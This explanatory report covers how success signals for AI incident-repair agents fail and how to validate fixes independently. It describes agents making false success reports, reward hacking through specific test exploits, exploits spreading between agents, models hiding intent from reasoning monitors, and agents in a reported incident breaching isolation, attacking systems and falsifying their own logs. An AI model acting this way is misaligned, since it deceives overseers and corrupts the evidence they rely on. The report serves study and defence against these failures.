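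The researchers built this test to try out their verifier, whose outcome checks rejected all 11 false reports. The test covers one model configuration on one artificial task, so the rate of 11 in 17 is weak evidence of how often agents make false reports in general. A better self-check would have been easy, because an agent that repeated the write every second for ten seconds would almost certainly have seen it fail.

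### Failures that trigger no check

An agent can also write its checks in advance, for a program that will run without supervision. In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) had agents write such programs and improve them over repeated trials in five simulated environments. These were two arcade games, a survival game, a cloud service where the program added and removed copies of the service to keep up with demand, and AppWorld, where the program compiled a daily report from several apps. For some programs, the researchers instructed the agent to include checks on whatever the program's rules relied on.

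The researchers then changed something about each environment and counted a failure if the program kept less than half of its original performance. In four of the five environments, the checks OpenAI's Codex had written missed 52% to 89% of the failures. The figure for the cloud service was 64%. In the survival game, the checks caught all eight failures.

In the arcade game Seaquest, a submarine rescues divers. One program checked that the number of divers on board went up whenever the submarine reached one. When the researchers made the divers swim away, the submarine never reached one again, and rescues fell to zero. The check raised no alarm because it had nothing to test, so the lack of alarms, like an empty error log, was not a reliable sign that the system was working.

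Codex could repair most of these failures once someone called it back, even without being told what had changed. Of the failures that had raised no alarm, it repaired 69 of 77 in Seaquest, all 37 in the cloud service and all 55 in AppWorld. However, these counts include programs that had no checks. The paper's percentages imply that only 16 of the 37 and 25 of the 55 came from programs whose checks had missed the failure. A program also counted as repaired if it got back above just half of its original performance, although the repaired Seaquest programs averaged 81%.

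To measure how much value is lost when failures go unreported, Cao and colleagues replayed ten-day deployments of the cloud service in which the program failed partway through. If nobody called the agent, the program delivered 37% of its normal value. It delivered 56% when the program's own checks raised the alarm, and 83% when an outside monitor that had learned what normal runs look like did so. Perfect repairs with the original checks would have raised the 56% by only three percentage points. But in the three environments where the outside monitor missed few failures, it also raised an alarm in more than half of the cases where a program still worked after a change.

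A much simpler rule, which raised an alarm when the program's count of successes fell below half its usual average, was nearly as good at catching failures. It missed 7% to 9% of failures in the two arcade games and the cloud service, with few false alarms. For the order service, the rule would count completed orders. The rule needs an outcome that the program can observe, and in AppWorld the program had no way to check whether its report was right.

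One paragraph added to Codex's instructions explained that only a broken check would call the agent back. With it, Codex wrote new programs that missed 6% of the failures in Seaquest, down from 69%, and none in AppWorld, down from 95%. The Seaquest programs checked that rescues kept happening within a time limit, and the AppWorld programs compared answers from independent sources. Three open models given the same paragraph in AppWorld still missed 84% to 100% of the failures. Asking Codex for broad coverage instead produced monitors that caught every failure but were useless, because they also raised an alarm in 99.8% of the episodes in which nothing had changed.

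The exact miss rates are uncertain. Five of the changes account for 187 of the 295 failures in Seaquest, and the researchers can rule out a true miss rate below one half only in AppWorld. The effect of the added paragraph on Codex is too large for this uncertainty to explain, but the researchers tested the paragraph in only two environments.

### Fixed rules and a learned monitor

Ordinary code can do some of this checking without a model's judgment. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, tested this on tasks where an agent collects figures with its tools and reports a total. One check recalculated the total from the tool results the agent had received, and another verified whether the agent had made every required tool call. Dubey compared these checks with a statistical monitor trained on healthy runs to flag unusual behavior.

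Together, the fixed checks caught 96% of failures and raised no false alarms in 63 healthy runs. The monitor caught 54% of the same failures and raised 11 false alarms. Dubey wrote the checks after looking at failures in these runs, so the comparison favours the checks. But on 120 later runs, the unchanged checks caught 93% of failures and raised no false alarms in 64 healthy runs. With only 64 healthy runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be around 5%.

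Most of the tests used small models on simple tasks. The approach works only if someone can write down in advance what a correct result requires. Recalculating a total also won't catch a wrong but plausible number from a tool, because the agent and the check will both use it.

The checks also helped agents repair failed runs. Dubey took 55 runs that had gone wrong, returned each to an earlier step and let the agent try again. Plain retries succeeded 16% of the time. The success rate was 45% when the agent was told which check had failed, and 36% when it was also given details of the error, often including the correct total.

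### Four judges and the same runs

Evaluators often use a model judge for questions that no fixed rule can decide, such as whether an agent was gaming a test. Fu and colleagues had four model judges rate Incident-Arena trials as honest, suspicious or a clear exploit. Of the 2,272 trials that all four rated, Claude Opus 5 flagged 15.0% as suspicious or worse, Claude Opus 5.5 20.2%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 28.4% and GPT-6 Astra 68.3%.

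Two judges that call nearly everything honest will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, which Clark and colleagues also reported for SREGym's judge, corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the share of trials on which the two judges agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each judge uses each label. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra agreed on 44.4% of trials. Claude Opus 5 called 85.0% of trials honest and 15.0% suspicious, while GPT-6 Astra called 31.7% honest and 65.1% suspicious. They would therefore agree by chance on 0.850 × 0.317 + 0.150 × 0.651 = 36.7% of trials, which gives a kappa of 0.12. This was the lowest kappa of the six pairs, and the highest was 0.67, for Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

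Much of the judges' disagreement was about how suspicious a trial had to be to count as gaming. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had a kappa of only 0.20 on their verdicts, but their rankings of the trials by suspicion had a correlation of 0.85. A company could use either judge to select the most suspicious 5% of runs for a person to review, but it shouldn't report either judge's percentage as the rate of gaming.

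The comparison can't show which judge was right, as Fu and colleagues acknowledge, because it has no independent record of which agents were gaming. It also leaves out every trial that any judge refused to rate, and Claude Opus 5.5 alone refused 696 of the 3,000. If attempts to attack the system were more common in the refused trials, the remaining sample understates how often they occurred.

### Judges that respond to wording

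An agent writes much of what a model judge reads, so its wording can affect the verdict. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) compared two web-browsing agents with nearly identical true success rates. One of the agents wrote confident, manipulative reasoning as it worked, and the judges GLM-4.1V and GPT-4o overestimated its success rate by 19.6 and 22.9 percentage points, even though they could also see its actions and screenshots.

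*Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) found the same weakness in mathematics, where wording should make no difference. All 14 judges tested were susceptible to persuasive language and often gave wrong solutions inflated scores. Changing the judge's prompt only partly reduced the effect. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that judges built on open models from 2024 often accepted a stock opening such as "Thought process:" on its own as a correct answer, even though their task was to compare the final answer with a reference.

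These judges are one or two generations old, and current models may be harder to fool this way. With any model, one precaution is to show the judge only the agent's commands and their results, without its reasoning, when the question is whether a repair worked. Reviewers who want to know whether an agent was gaming still need the reasoning, because the agent sometimes openly admits it there.

### When judges agree with experts

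Judges do much better with a rubric, which is a list of specific criteria to mark as met or not met. In *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional reasoning, two of three judges reached an average kappa of about 0.60 with human experts over 101 tasks. The experts reached 0.59 with each other, so replacing one of them with a model would have changed agreement little. *LexRubric* (2026) reports similar results for legal work, with 79% agreement and a kappa of 0.59 between the judge and three legal experts. The checklist judge in SREGym reached a higher kappa of 0.90, perhaps because a diagnosis of a planted fault has a known right answer.

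Model judges agree less with people when the criteria are a matter of taste. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared five judges with three people on the same answers. Agreement between judges and people was 88% as high as agreement among the people on the quality of the work, but only 58% and 66% as high on two subjective criteria. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), a majority vote of three judges on which output was better overall matched the experts' majority 69% of the time, a kappa of just 0.30.

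That result also shows that neither a vote among judges nor their agreement guarantees accuracy. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, rewrote the criteria on which five judges disagreed most. For a collection of summaries, the judges then agreed more with each other, but their agreement with experts didn't detectably change. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) suggests that judges agree because they base their scores on the same surface features. Its three judges ranked 32 models almost identically (a correlation of 0.99) but agreed less about individual answers (0.72). A judge could therefore be good enough to choose between two repair agents but unreliable for certifying a particular repair.

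### What the agent's account leaves out

Better judges and clearer rubrics can't supply evidence that is missing from the record. If an agent restarts an order service and accurately reports that responses are fast again, the report will be the same whether the restart lost 40 orders or none. A judge that reads only the report can't tell the two cases apart, and using a panel of five judges doesn't help, because they all read the same report.

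Dubey's measurements of a judge built on Gemini 2.5 Flash fit this explanation. The judge caught all 21 runs in which the agent had drifted from its goal, a failure visible in what the agent wrote. But it caught only 18% of runs in which corrupted data had entered the agent's context, probably because much of that data looked normal. Across all types of failure, it caught 55% of runs.

A judge can still notice that the evidence is insufficient. In the test where the fault returned every second, the record would have shown only one successful write, and a careful judge could have refused to certify a repair on that basis. But the judge would need access to the database to find out whether a restart had lost any orders.

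## Training on the success signal, and reported incidents of gaming

A flawed check does more damage when a company also uses it to train the agent. Each false pass is then a reward as well as a wrong verdict, and it makes the agent more likely to repeat the behavior that passed.

### How training turns a flaw into a habit

In GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common method of reinforcement learning, the model attempts the same problem several times and the training program compares the attempts with each other. Attempt *i*, with reward *R*ᵢ, gets the advantage

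$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar{R}}{s_R}$$

where *R̄* is the average reward in the group and *s*ᵣ its standard deviation. Training makes an attempt's steps more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a hard problem, and the reward is 5 for a pass and 1 for a failure. If every attempt fails, the rewards are all equal and the model learns nothing. But if 15 honest attempts fail and one passes by stopping the test program early, the passing attempt gets an advantage of 3.75 and the others get −0.25 each. Training therefore strongly reinforces the exploit the first time it works. It would have reinforced a correct solution equally, because the formula contains only the reward.

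An exploit can also displace a skill that the model already has. Suppose eight of the 16 attempts are honest and half of those pass, while all eight exploits pass. The overall pass rate is 75%, so the honest attempts score below average and training makes them less likely. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that in a controlled test where models could edit both a program and its tests, models that could solve the problems honestly switched to exploits that took less effort. By the same arithmetic, an agent rewarded for clearing alerts would learn to choose a restart that always clears them over a patch that works half the time.

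### A leaky evaluator and a strict one

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 1,461 hard programming contest problems. The reward came from a leaky evaluator, an ordinary test program that also loaded files the model submitted. A submission could therefore pass by ending the tests early, by returning an object that compares as equal to any expected answer, or by changing how the test program reports its results. A strict evaluator ran the same tests in isolation and compared the answers as text, which blocked all three exploits. The researchers used it only to audit the results, not to train the models.

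In one version of the experiment, the instructions described the three exploits. During training, the pass rate on the leaky evaluator used for training rose for all four models, while the pass rate on the strict one stayed near zero. Almost every pass was an exploit, so the steady rise in the training score gave a false impression of progress.

Instructions forbidding the exploits delayed and modestly reduced their use but didn't prevent it. Some of these instructions said that only dangerously misaligned AIs would use the exploits.

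In the other version, the models had learned about the test software from synthetic documents earlier in training, and the instructions didn't mention exploits. A gap opened for all four models again, although the smallest one started using the exploits later and used them less. The two Qwen models also passed some problems on the strict evaluator, but mostly by hard-coding the expected answers. The strict evaluator used the same test cases, so it accepted these solutions and also overstated how much the models could do.

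A submission counted as a confirmed exploit only if it contained one of the three known methods, passed the leaky evaluator and failed the strict one. Hu and colleagues checked 400 such submissions by hand and agreed with the label every time. This shows that the label is reliable when it applies, but it doesn't show how many other exploits the label misses.

The problems were very hard for models of this size, so honest attempts rarely earned any reward. The gap would probably be smaller with a stronger model or easier problems. But repair agents also meet incidents they can't fix, and any pass they get on those is false.

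The models' written reasoning did not reliably show what they had done. When the instructions forbade exploits, the two Qwen models openly acknowledged their exploits in fewer than 2% of cases, while Google's Gemma did so in about 89%. In the version with synthetic documents, Gemma hid or disguised nearly all of its exploits. The training reward covered the format of the reasoning but not its content, so training had not directly rewarded concealment.

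In a follow-up test, the smaller Qwen model still identified the exploits as cheating when asked factual questions about them, which suggests that it had retained information about what they were. When asked about its own work, it often described the same code as a safeguard against cheating.

### How exploits spread between agents

Hu and colleagues then tested whether agents without this training would copy the exploits. They showed each agent several programs that a trained model had written for other problems and that had passed the leaky evaluator. The table gives results for ten examples from the larger Qwen model, whose usual exploit was to change the test report. The last column covers only problems on which the agent's first program failed and the agent could try again.

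| Agent | First programs that were exploits | Problems with an exploit after a first failure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 19% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 25% |

GPT-5.5 seems not to use exploits on its first attempt, but it adopted one on a quarter of the problems it had already failed once. The figures in the last column are less certain because some are based on few problems and vary a lot between runs. An evaluation that stopped after one attempt would still have missed this behaviour.

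The rate also depended on the form of the exploit. Claude Opus 4.7's rate was 19% instead of 85% when the examples came from Gemma, which usually ended the tests early. Hu and colleagues think the Qwen model's files were easier to copy because they resembled ordinary test configuration.

Exploits also passed through shared memory and written plans. Llama-3.3-70B produced an exploit on 41% of problems when the trained Qwen model planned the work and revised its plan after each failure, and on none when the planner was untrained.

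Whether an exploit keeps spreading after the original agent has gone depends on how often other agents succeed honestly. If exploits are still rare, each round multiplies their share of the passing programs by about

$$\mathcal{R}=\frac{k\,\theta_1}{u_0}$$

Here *k* is the number of examples an agent sees, θ₁ is the chance that it copies an exploit when one of them contains it, and *u*₀ is its chance of passing without any exploits to copy. Suppose *k* is 5 and θ₁ is 10%. If *u*₀ is 80%, ℛ is 0.63 and the exploit dies out. If *u*₀ is only 25%, ℛ is 2 and the exploit's share doubles. The formula assumes that agents pick examples at random and respond the same way each time, which may not be true of real teams. Still, it explains why exploits lasted longer on hard problems in the experiments.

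A company could create the same conditions with a shared library of past fixes, like the memory that Azure SRE Agent uses. If the company adds any fix that cleared an alert, restarts that hid a fault will make up a larger share of the entries for the hardest faults to repair. This is a prediction, because Hu and colleagues tested only Python programming.

Code review by separate agents blocked most exploits, but most of the reviewers let more exploits through when they could see that the program had passed its tests. The reviewers also rejected some correct programs.

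### From gaming tests to other misbehaviour

A model that learns to game its tests may also start to behave badly in other ways. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on exploitable coding tasks from the company's own training process. According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models that learned the exploits went on to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with malicious users and sabotage safety research. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow bad behaviour produces broader ones.

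MacDiarmid and colleagues tested three remedies: preventing the exploits, making the later safety training more varied, and inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that exploiting the tests is acceptable in this case. The idea is that a model with permission doesn't learn to see itself as breaking rules. According to Jose and Stastny, inoculation prompting prevented the broader misbehaviour most reliably.

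Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect and the remedy with the open model Llama-3.3-70B. Models that learned to exploit the tests became more misaligned, while inoculated models scored about the same as models that had never learned the exploits. The researchers also tried to give the model the same permission in advance, through about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as useful. The model then described reward hacking favorably, but after training it was more misaligned than models that hadn't been given the documents.

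Other attempts gave weaker results. At the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment with four open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). When the instructions described the exploits, all four models learned them, but the broader misbehaviour was inconsistent. In one test, a model could frame a colleague for a legal violation to gain influence. A small model did so in 65% of trials after one training run and 39% after another with the same set-up. Jose and Stastny note that this study found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting.

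There is therefore fairly good evidence that learned gaming can spread to unrelated behaviour, but how often it does so seems to depend on the model and the details of training. Inoculation prompting also doesn't solve the problem for someone who has to certify repairs, because the inoculated models still exploited the tests and their passes were still false. Only closing the loophole addresses both the false passes and the spread to other behaviour.

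### Good character and closed loopholes

Developers also train models to follow written principles. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested whether a model with a firm rule against gaming would resist a reward for it. They trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, to follow a constitution that included the rule never to game an evaluation, then trained it on coding tasks that rewarded gaming.

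Without training on the constitution, the model's rate of gaming on contest problems with contradictory tests rose from 3% to 38%. Models trained on the constitution still learned to game these tests, and continuing to reward them for following it during the coding training didn't reduce the gaming. The constitution training had some lasting effect, since these models gamed less on short writing tasks that looked nothing like the coding ones. But monitoring programs caught a smaller share of their exploits than of the original model's.

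Xiaomi's developers focused on the tasks instead. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on the company's language model, describes agents that were supposed to repair bugs in open-source projects but found the published fixes and built their patches from them. Such a patch may well fix the bug and pass the tests, but the pass is misleading about the agent's skill because it doesn't show that the agent could repair a bug nobody has fixed before.

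The developers removed leaked solutions from the training environments and restricted access to them, then had a dedicated agent look for remaining exploits. They repeated this until the agent found none. That is a sensible stopping point, but it depends on how good the dedicated agent is at finding exploits, and the agent in training may later become better at it.

### Reading the agent's reasoning

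In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied gaming during training. According to Khursheed and colleagues' account of the study, a monitor that read the agents' reasoning caught far more gaming in coding tasks than one with access only to their actions. But when the researchers trained the agents against that monitor, the agents learned to hide their intent. The reasoning had become another success signal, which the agents could optimise like any other.

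OpenAI still relies on this kind of monitoring. Its *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced tests of how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's chain of thought, its written reasoning before an answer. The company tries not to reward or penalise that reasoning in training, but in 2026 it disclosed that it had sometimes done so by accident. Its *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports no clear loss of monitorability, although the company couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* states that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the disclosure had raised.

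Training can change what a model reasons about even when the reward ignores the reasoning. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI examined a part of o3's training that came before any safety training. During this stage, the model increasingly reasoned about how its work would be graded or monitored, and it searched more often for a grader it assumed was there. On an impossible programming task, such reasoning appeared in 62% of runs late in this stage and in 58% of runs with the released model.

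A model can reason about its grader without gaming it. OpenAI observed that the rate of successful reward hacking stayed very low during this part of the training, and the model showed no misaligned behaviour on two of MacDiarmid's tests. This doesn't contradict MacDiarmid's result, which concerns models that had learned to game regularly, but it suggests that a model can become skilled at thinking about verifiers before it uses that skill much. Hu and colleagues also found that models sometimes conceal exploits without being rewarded for it, so leaving the reasoning out of the reward may not be enough to keep the reasoning honest.

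### Three scores for one model

Gaming can make it impossible to tell how capable an agent is. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In some runs the model extracted information about hidden tests, and in one task it found source code that revealed the expected answer.

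METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Leaving out the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The interval was this wide because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data.

Counting the cheating runs as failures could give too low a result, since the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving them out would be fair only if cheating were unrelated to how hard a task was for the model, which is unlikely. METR doesn't consider any of the three results a robust measurement. It relied partly on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI to conclude that the model wasn't far beyond its competitors.

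An exploit that METR missed would count as an honest success in all three figures. METR adds that the wording of its instructions may have affected how often the model cheated. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says it didn't change its conclusions in response.

METR was somewhat reassured that the cheating was so easy to see, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. If a later model appears to cheat much less, METR may become more worried, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. Likewise, people who run repair agents can't tell from a drop in detected gaming alone whether the agents are gaming less or hiding it better.

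### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI says the main cause was a highly capable research model, used only internally and running with reduced safeguards. The company invited outside investigators, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives their findings.

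About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually been given tasks that an unintended flaw in the test made impossible. Gabor and colleagues saw a similar pattern in coding, where agents rarely hard-coded answers except on ambiguous problems, most of which had tests that rejected valid solutions.

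METR judged that the agents' main motive seemed to be understanding how the test's scorer worked, rather than stealing the answers. The agents had already found a general way to produce the answers the test required. But in their reasoning, they assumed the scorer would also check whether they had obtained the answers legitimately, so they looked for ways to deceive it. As far as METR understands, OpenAI hadn't switched on any such check, so the agents could have passed with the answers they had, and much of their effort was unnecessary.

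Some agents also tampered with the record of their own actions. METR found small falsified passages in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. A capable agent may be able to change the log that a reviewer reads to decide whether a repair was honest.

The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 long transcripts. They delegated much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR says the removals didn't affect anything important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR's account of the motive of the agents it studied is a judgement based on their written reasoning and messages.

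The incident can't be used to estimate how often agents game their tests, because the investigators studied the agents that had joined the message board, out of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched in these tests. OpenAI's technical report calls reward hacking "a common problem in training and evaluations", but that refers to the company's general experience.

### Repair agents in production

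Neither METR report concerns an agent that a company had deployed to repair a live service. The closest production evidence is the Zendesk customer's test described earlier. But the false passes in that test came from the vendor's rule and a slow support queue, and the customer reported no sign that the agent had exploited either.

Gaming in production would be hard to document even if it had happened many times. A repair that passes its check normally closes the incident, so nobody has a reason to investigate it. To show that an agent gamed the signal, a company would need independent evidence that the fault was still there when the signal cleared, and an intact record of what the agent knew and reported.

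## Independent validation: how to test a fix and the signal that certifies it

A company can reduce false passes by testing each fix more thoroughly before certifying it. It can also measure how often its usual success signal certifies a fix that didn't work. Both require evidence that the agent can't influence.

### Reproducing the failure

The most direct way to test a fix is to try to trigger the original failure again. An engineer writes a program that does this, called a reproducer, and runs it before and after the fix. The first run has to fail, because a reproducer that can't detect the fault would pass any fix. Because the engineer controls when the failure is triggered, the agent is also less likely to get credit for a recovery that would have happened anyway.

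Suppose the order service normally handles 100,000 requests an hour, so it leaks about 5 kilobytes per request. An engineer could start a test copy that can handle heavy traffic and send it a million requests in an hour. If the leak is still there, memory will rise from 2 to 7 gigabytes, the point at which responses slow down, in one hour instead of ten. A service that the agent has only restarted will fail this test. Extra traffic shortens the test only because this leak grows with the number of requests rather than with time.

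C and Yashwanth's *Executable Ground Truth* presents TraceRoot, a small benchmark built on this principle. An agent reads the logs of an application made up of several services and edits the faulty source file, and an end-to-end reproducer verifies the patch without a model judge. Three models with reasoning switched on fixed all five incidents, while three without it fixed one each, mostly because they never finished. C and Yashwanth's *Compositional Investigation* reports that grok-4-1-fast scored five out of five with reasoning and one out of five without. With so few incidents, a model that fixes all five could still have a true success rate of only 48%, so TraceRoot is more useful as a design to copy than as a measurement.

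Reproducing a failure takes an engineer's time and a copy of the system, and some failures depend on production data or timing that the copy doesn't reproduce. A pass also covers only the trigger the engineer chose. If both purchases and refunds leak memory but the reproducer sends only purchases, a patch that fixes only the purchase leak will pass.

### Watching, restarting and checking for damage

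Monitoring the service under its normal traffic covers triggers nobody thought of and prevents false passes that come from checking too early or at a quiet time. The main drawback is the wait, which for a fault that recurs at random is about three times the average gap between recurrences. The agent also shouldn't choose when monitoring begins, because it could pick a favourable moment. Incident-Arena (Fu et al.) prevents this by stopping the agent's process first and starting the clock at the beginning of the next cycle of simulated traffic.

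For the order service, the engineer has to keep watching until a healthy copy's memory use would have levelled off.

Restarting the service catches a change that exists only in the running program, as in the 782 Incident-Arena failures where the change didn't last. It would expose an agent that had patched the running copy of the order service but not the stored version from which new copies start. But a restart alone can't test a fix for the leak, because it hides the problem for another ten hours. The test also has to repeat the trigger by sending traffic while watching memory.

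A restart test also interrupts customers and could lose more orders on this service. It is safer to run the test on a copy, or to stop sending orders to the service and let it save the ones it has before restarting it.

None of these tests would find the 40 orders that the agent's restart lost. Someone has to compare records from two separate systems to find them. Suppose the payment provider recorded 5,000 payments in the hour before the restart, and the order database holds 4,960 matching orders. The company can then see how many orders are missing and which customers to contact. If the only record was in the restarted program's memory, the company may have to wait for customers to complain.

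Validation should also cover functions the fix wasn't supposed to affect. For the order service, that could mean placing, changing and refunding an order after the patch. In the audit by Wang and colleagues, half of the patches that reviewers judged wrong had broken something that worked before. These tests take time to write and maintain, and they cover only the functions someone remembered to include.

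Limits on what the agent may change block fixes that improve a reading by doing harm. Fu and colleagues designed their safety checks to stop shortcuts such as emptying a queue, granting overly broad permissions or disabling traffic. They also recorded which settings agents changed in 439 of the failed trials that went beyond the permitted scope:

| What the agent changed | Failed trials |
|---|---|
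| A setting in a different part of the system from the fault | 261 |
| A neighbouring setting in the right part of the system | 70 |
| The right setting, but beyond its permitted value | 57 |
| A protected setting on the database server | 51 |

The 57 cases in the third row show why the limits have to cover the values an agent can set as well as the settings it can change. Narrow limits can block an unusual but valid repair, so the agent needs a way to request an exception. Limits also can't detect a fix that does too little. Restarting the order service, for example, would pass this check because it would normally be within scope.

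### Protecting the evidence

An agent that can change the measurements, or the program that evaluates them, can defeat all of these tests. In Incident-Arena, agents read metrics and logs through a read-only interface and can't reach the systems that store them. Missing or malformed evidence counts as a failure. This rule stops an agent from passing by breaking the data collection, but it also fails a good repair if the collection breaks for another reason.

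A verifier also shouldn't run anything the agent supplies. The leaky evaluator in Hu and colleagues' training study loaded files the models had submitted, and an early Incident-Arena grader unpacked and ran data an agent had sent. In both cases, the agent's code ran inside the program meant to grade it.

Isolating the verifier takes extra infrastructure and someone to maintain it. It also can't block a restart that improves the response times without any tampering.

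A separate way to observe the system protects against failures in the monitoring. For example, a program outside the company's network could buy a product from the shop every five minutes, varying the product and the amount, and confirm that each order reaches the database. Staff would have to keep these test orders out of the warehouse and the accounts. The program would also be slow to find rare errors, taking about three and a half days on average to hit one that affects one order in a thousand.

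Two observations are independent only if they don't share a weak point. If two dashboards get their data from one collector, a fault in the collector can make both wrong. Du and colleagues similarly warn that several agents repeating a claim from one logbook entry don't corroborate it. They also recommend that the workflow distinguish a search that found nothing from one that never ran properly because an instrument was unavailable, access was restricted or collection failed.

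Their advice to record diagnosis, change, execution and verified recovery separately also helps expose a weak fix. For the order service, the four records might look like this:

| Record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Memory grows by half a gigabyte an hour; probable leak |
| Proposed change | Restart the service |
| Authorised execution | Engineer on call approved; restart completed at 03:05 |
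| Verified recovery | Response time normal at 03:20; memory growth not yet checked |

The first two entries don't match, because a restart doesn't remove a leak. A single entry such as "memory problem, restarted, resolved" would hide the mismatch. Separate records also preserve the information the agent had when it acted, which a reviewer needs to tell an honest mistake from gaming. They take little effort to keep, but the agent shouldn't write all of them. The system that carries out the change should record the execution, and the verifier should record the recovery.

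### Calibrating the signal in both directions

Few companies will test every fix this thoroughly, so most certificates will still depend on a signal that takes less work to obtain. A company can test that signal on fixes it already knows worked or failed.

The signal must at least pass a reference fix and fail a run in which nothing is done. Both tests are needed to rule out a signal that passes everything or rejects everything. Fu and colleagues repeat both in every experiment, in case a change in the environment has altered how the checks behave. They found this requirement in none of the published descriptions of 12 other benchmarks, although some of the benchmarks may meet it anyway.

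Partial fixes are a harder test and more closely resemble most real false passes. The company could stage five cases on a copy of the order service that has already lost 40 orders. In the table, "restored" means customers are getting normal service again, and "repaired" means the fault and the damage are gone.

| Staged case | Restored? | Repaired? |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | No | No |
| Mute the alert | No | No |
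| Restart the service | Yes | No |
| Patch the leak and restart, but leave the 40 orders missing | Yes | No |
| Patch the leak, restart and recover the orders | Yes | Yes |

Half an hour of normal response times correctly identifies the last three cases as restored, but it doesn't distinguish between them. A check that waits for alert notifications to stop would be less reliable, because it would also pass the muted alert.

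Engineers can stage only the false passes they have already thought of. Adversarial testers, whether people or agents, look for others by trying to make the signal pass without fixing the fault. Fu and colleagues had several agents attack their tasks this way and had other agents look for flaws that would be unfair to an honest agent. Testers of the order service might reject large orders to save memory, answer health checks with a stored page, or schedule a restart just before each measurement. Each successful attack gives the company a specific weakness to correct. If the testers find nothing, the signal may be sound, or the testers may have lacked the skill to break it.

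### Auditing a random sample

Staged cases show which mistakes a signal can make, but not how often it makes them in practice. To measure that, the company has to thoroughly check a random sample of the fixes it has certified. Reviewing only suspicious cases would find more false passes but couldn't give their overall rate. Model judges can help choose extra cases for review, but their verdicts depend too much on wording and thresholds to replace the random audit.

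A clean audit is weaker evidence than it may seem. If a share *p* of certified fixes are false, the chance of finding none in *n* audits is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The largest rate that would still produce a clean audit at least 5% of the time is

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

With 60 audits and no false passes, the upper bound on the false-pass rate is 4.9%. A company that certifies 1,000 fixes a month could have nearly 50 false passes a month and still get this result. To lower the bound to 1%, it would need about 300 audits with no false passes, and to lower it to 0.1%, about 3,000.

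The formula holds only if the auditors catch every false pass they examine. If they catch only 80%, the bound for 60 clean audits rises to about 6%. They will catch fewer if they audit soon after the fix, because some faults won't have had time to return.

An overall rate can also hide a bad result for one kind of fix. If restarts make up a tenth of certified fixes, a sample of 60 will contain about six of them. Even if all six audits are clean, the false-pass rate for restarts could still be as high as 39%. It makes sense to sample rare or risky types of fix more heavily, then weight the results to calculate the overall rate.

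The company should audit some rejected fixes too, since a signal that rejects good fixes wastes work and may push an agent towards gaming it. It also needs a new sample after it retrains the agent or changes the signal, because the old error rate may no longer apply.

### Comparing with incidents nobody touched

An audit can confirm that a problem is gone without showing that the agent solved it. Some problems go away by themselves, such as the brief disturbances that Clark and colleagues inject in SREGym. To measure the agent's contribution, a company needs a comparison group of similar incidents in which the agent doesn't act, or acts later.

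Suppose a company randomly divides 800 minor incidents into two groups of 400. In one group, the agent acts immediately, and 80% of the alerts clear within half an hour. In the other, the agent waits half an hour before acting, and 70% clear during the wait. The agent's estimated effect is 10 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 4 to 16. Seven out of eight alerts that cleared in the first group would probably have cleared without the agent, but a dashboard would count all the cleared alerts as the agent's fixes. With only 100 incidents in each group, the interval would run from −2 to 22, and the company couldn't be confident that the agent had helped at all.

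Random assignment works best for problems where a short wait does little harm, such as a stuck port on a camera that nobody is using. During a serious outage, a company can't leave customers waiting for an experiment. It could instead randomly assign such incidents to the agent or an engineer, but that would measure which does better, not how often the service would recover without help.

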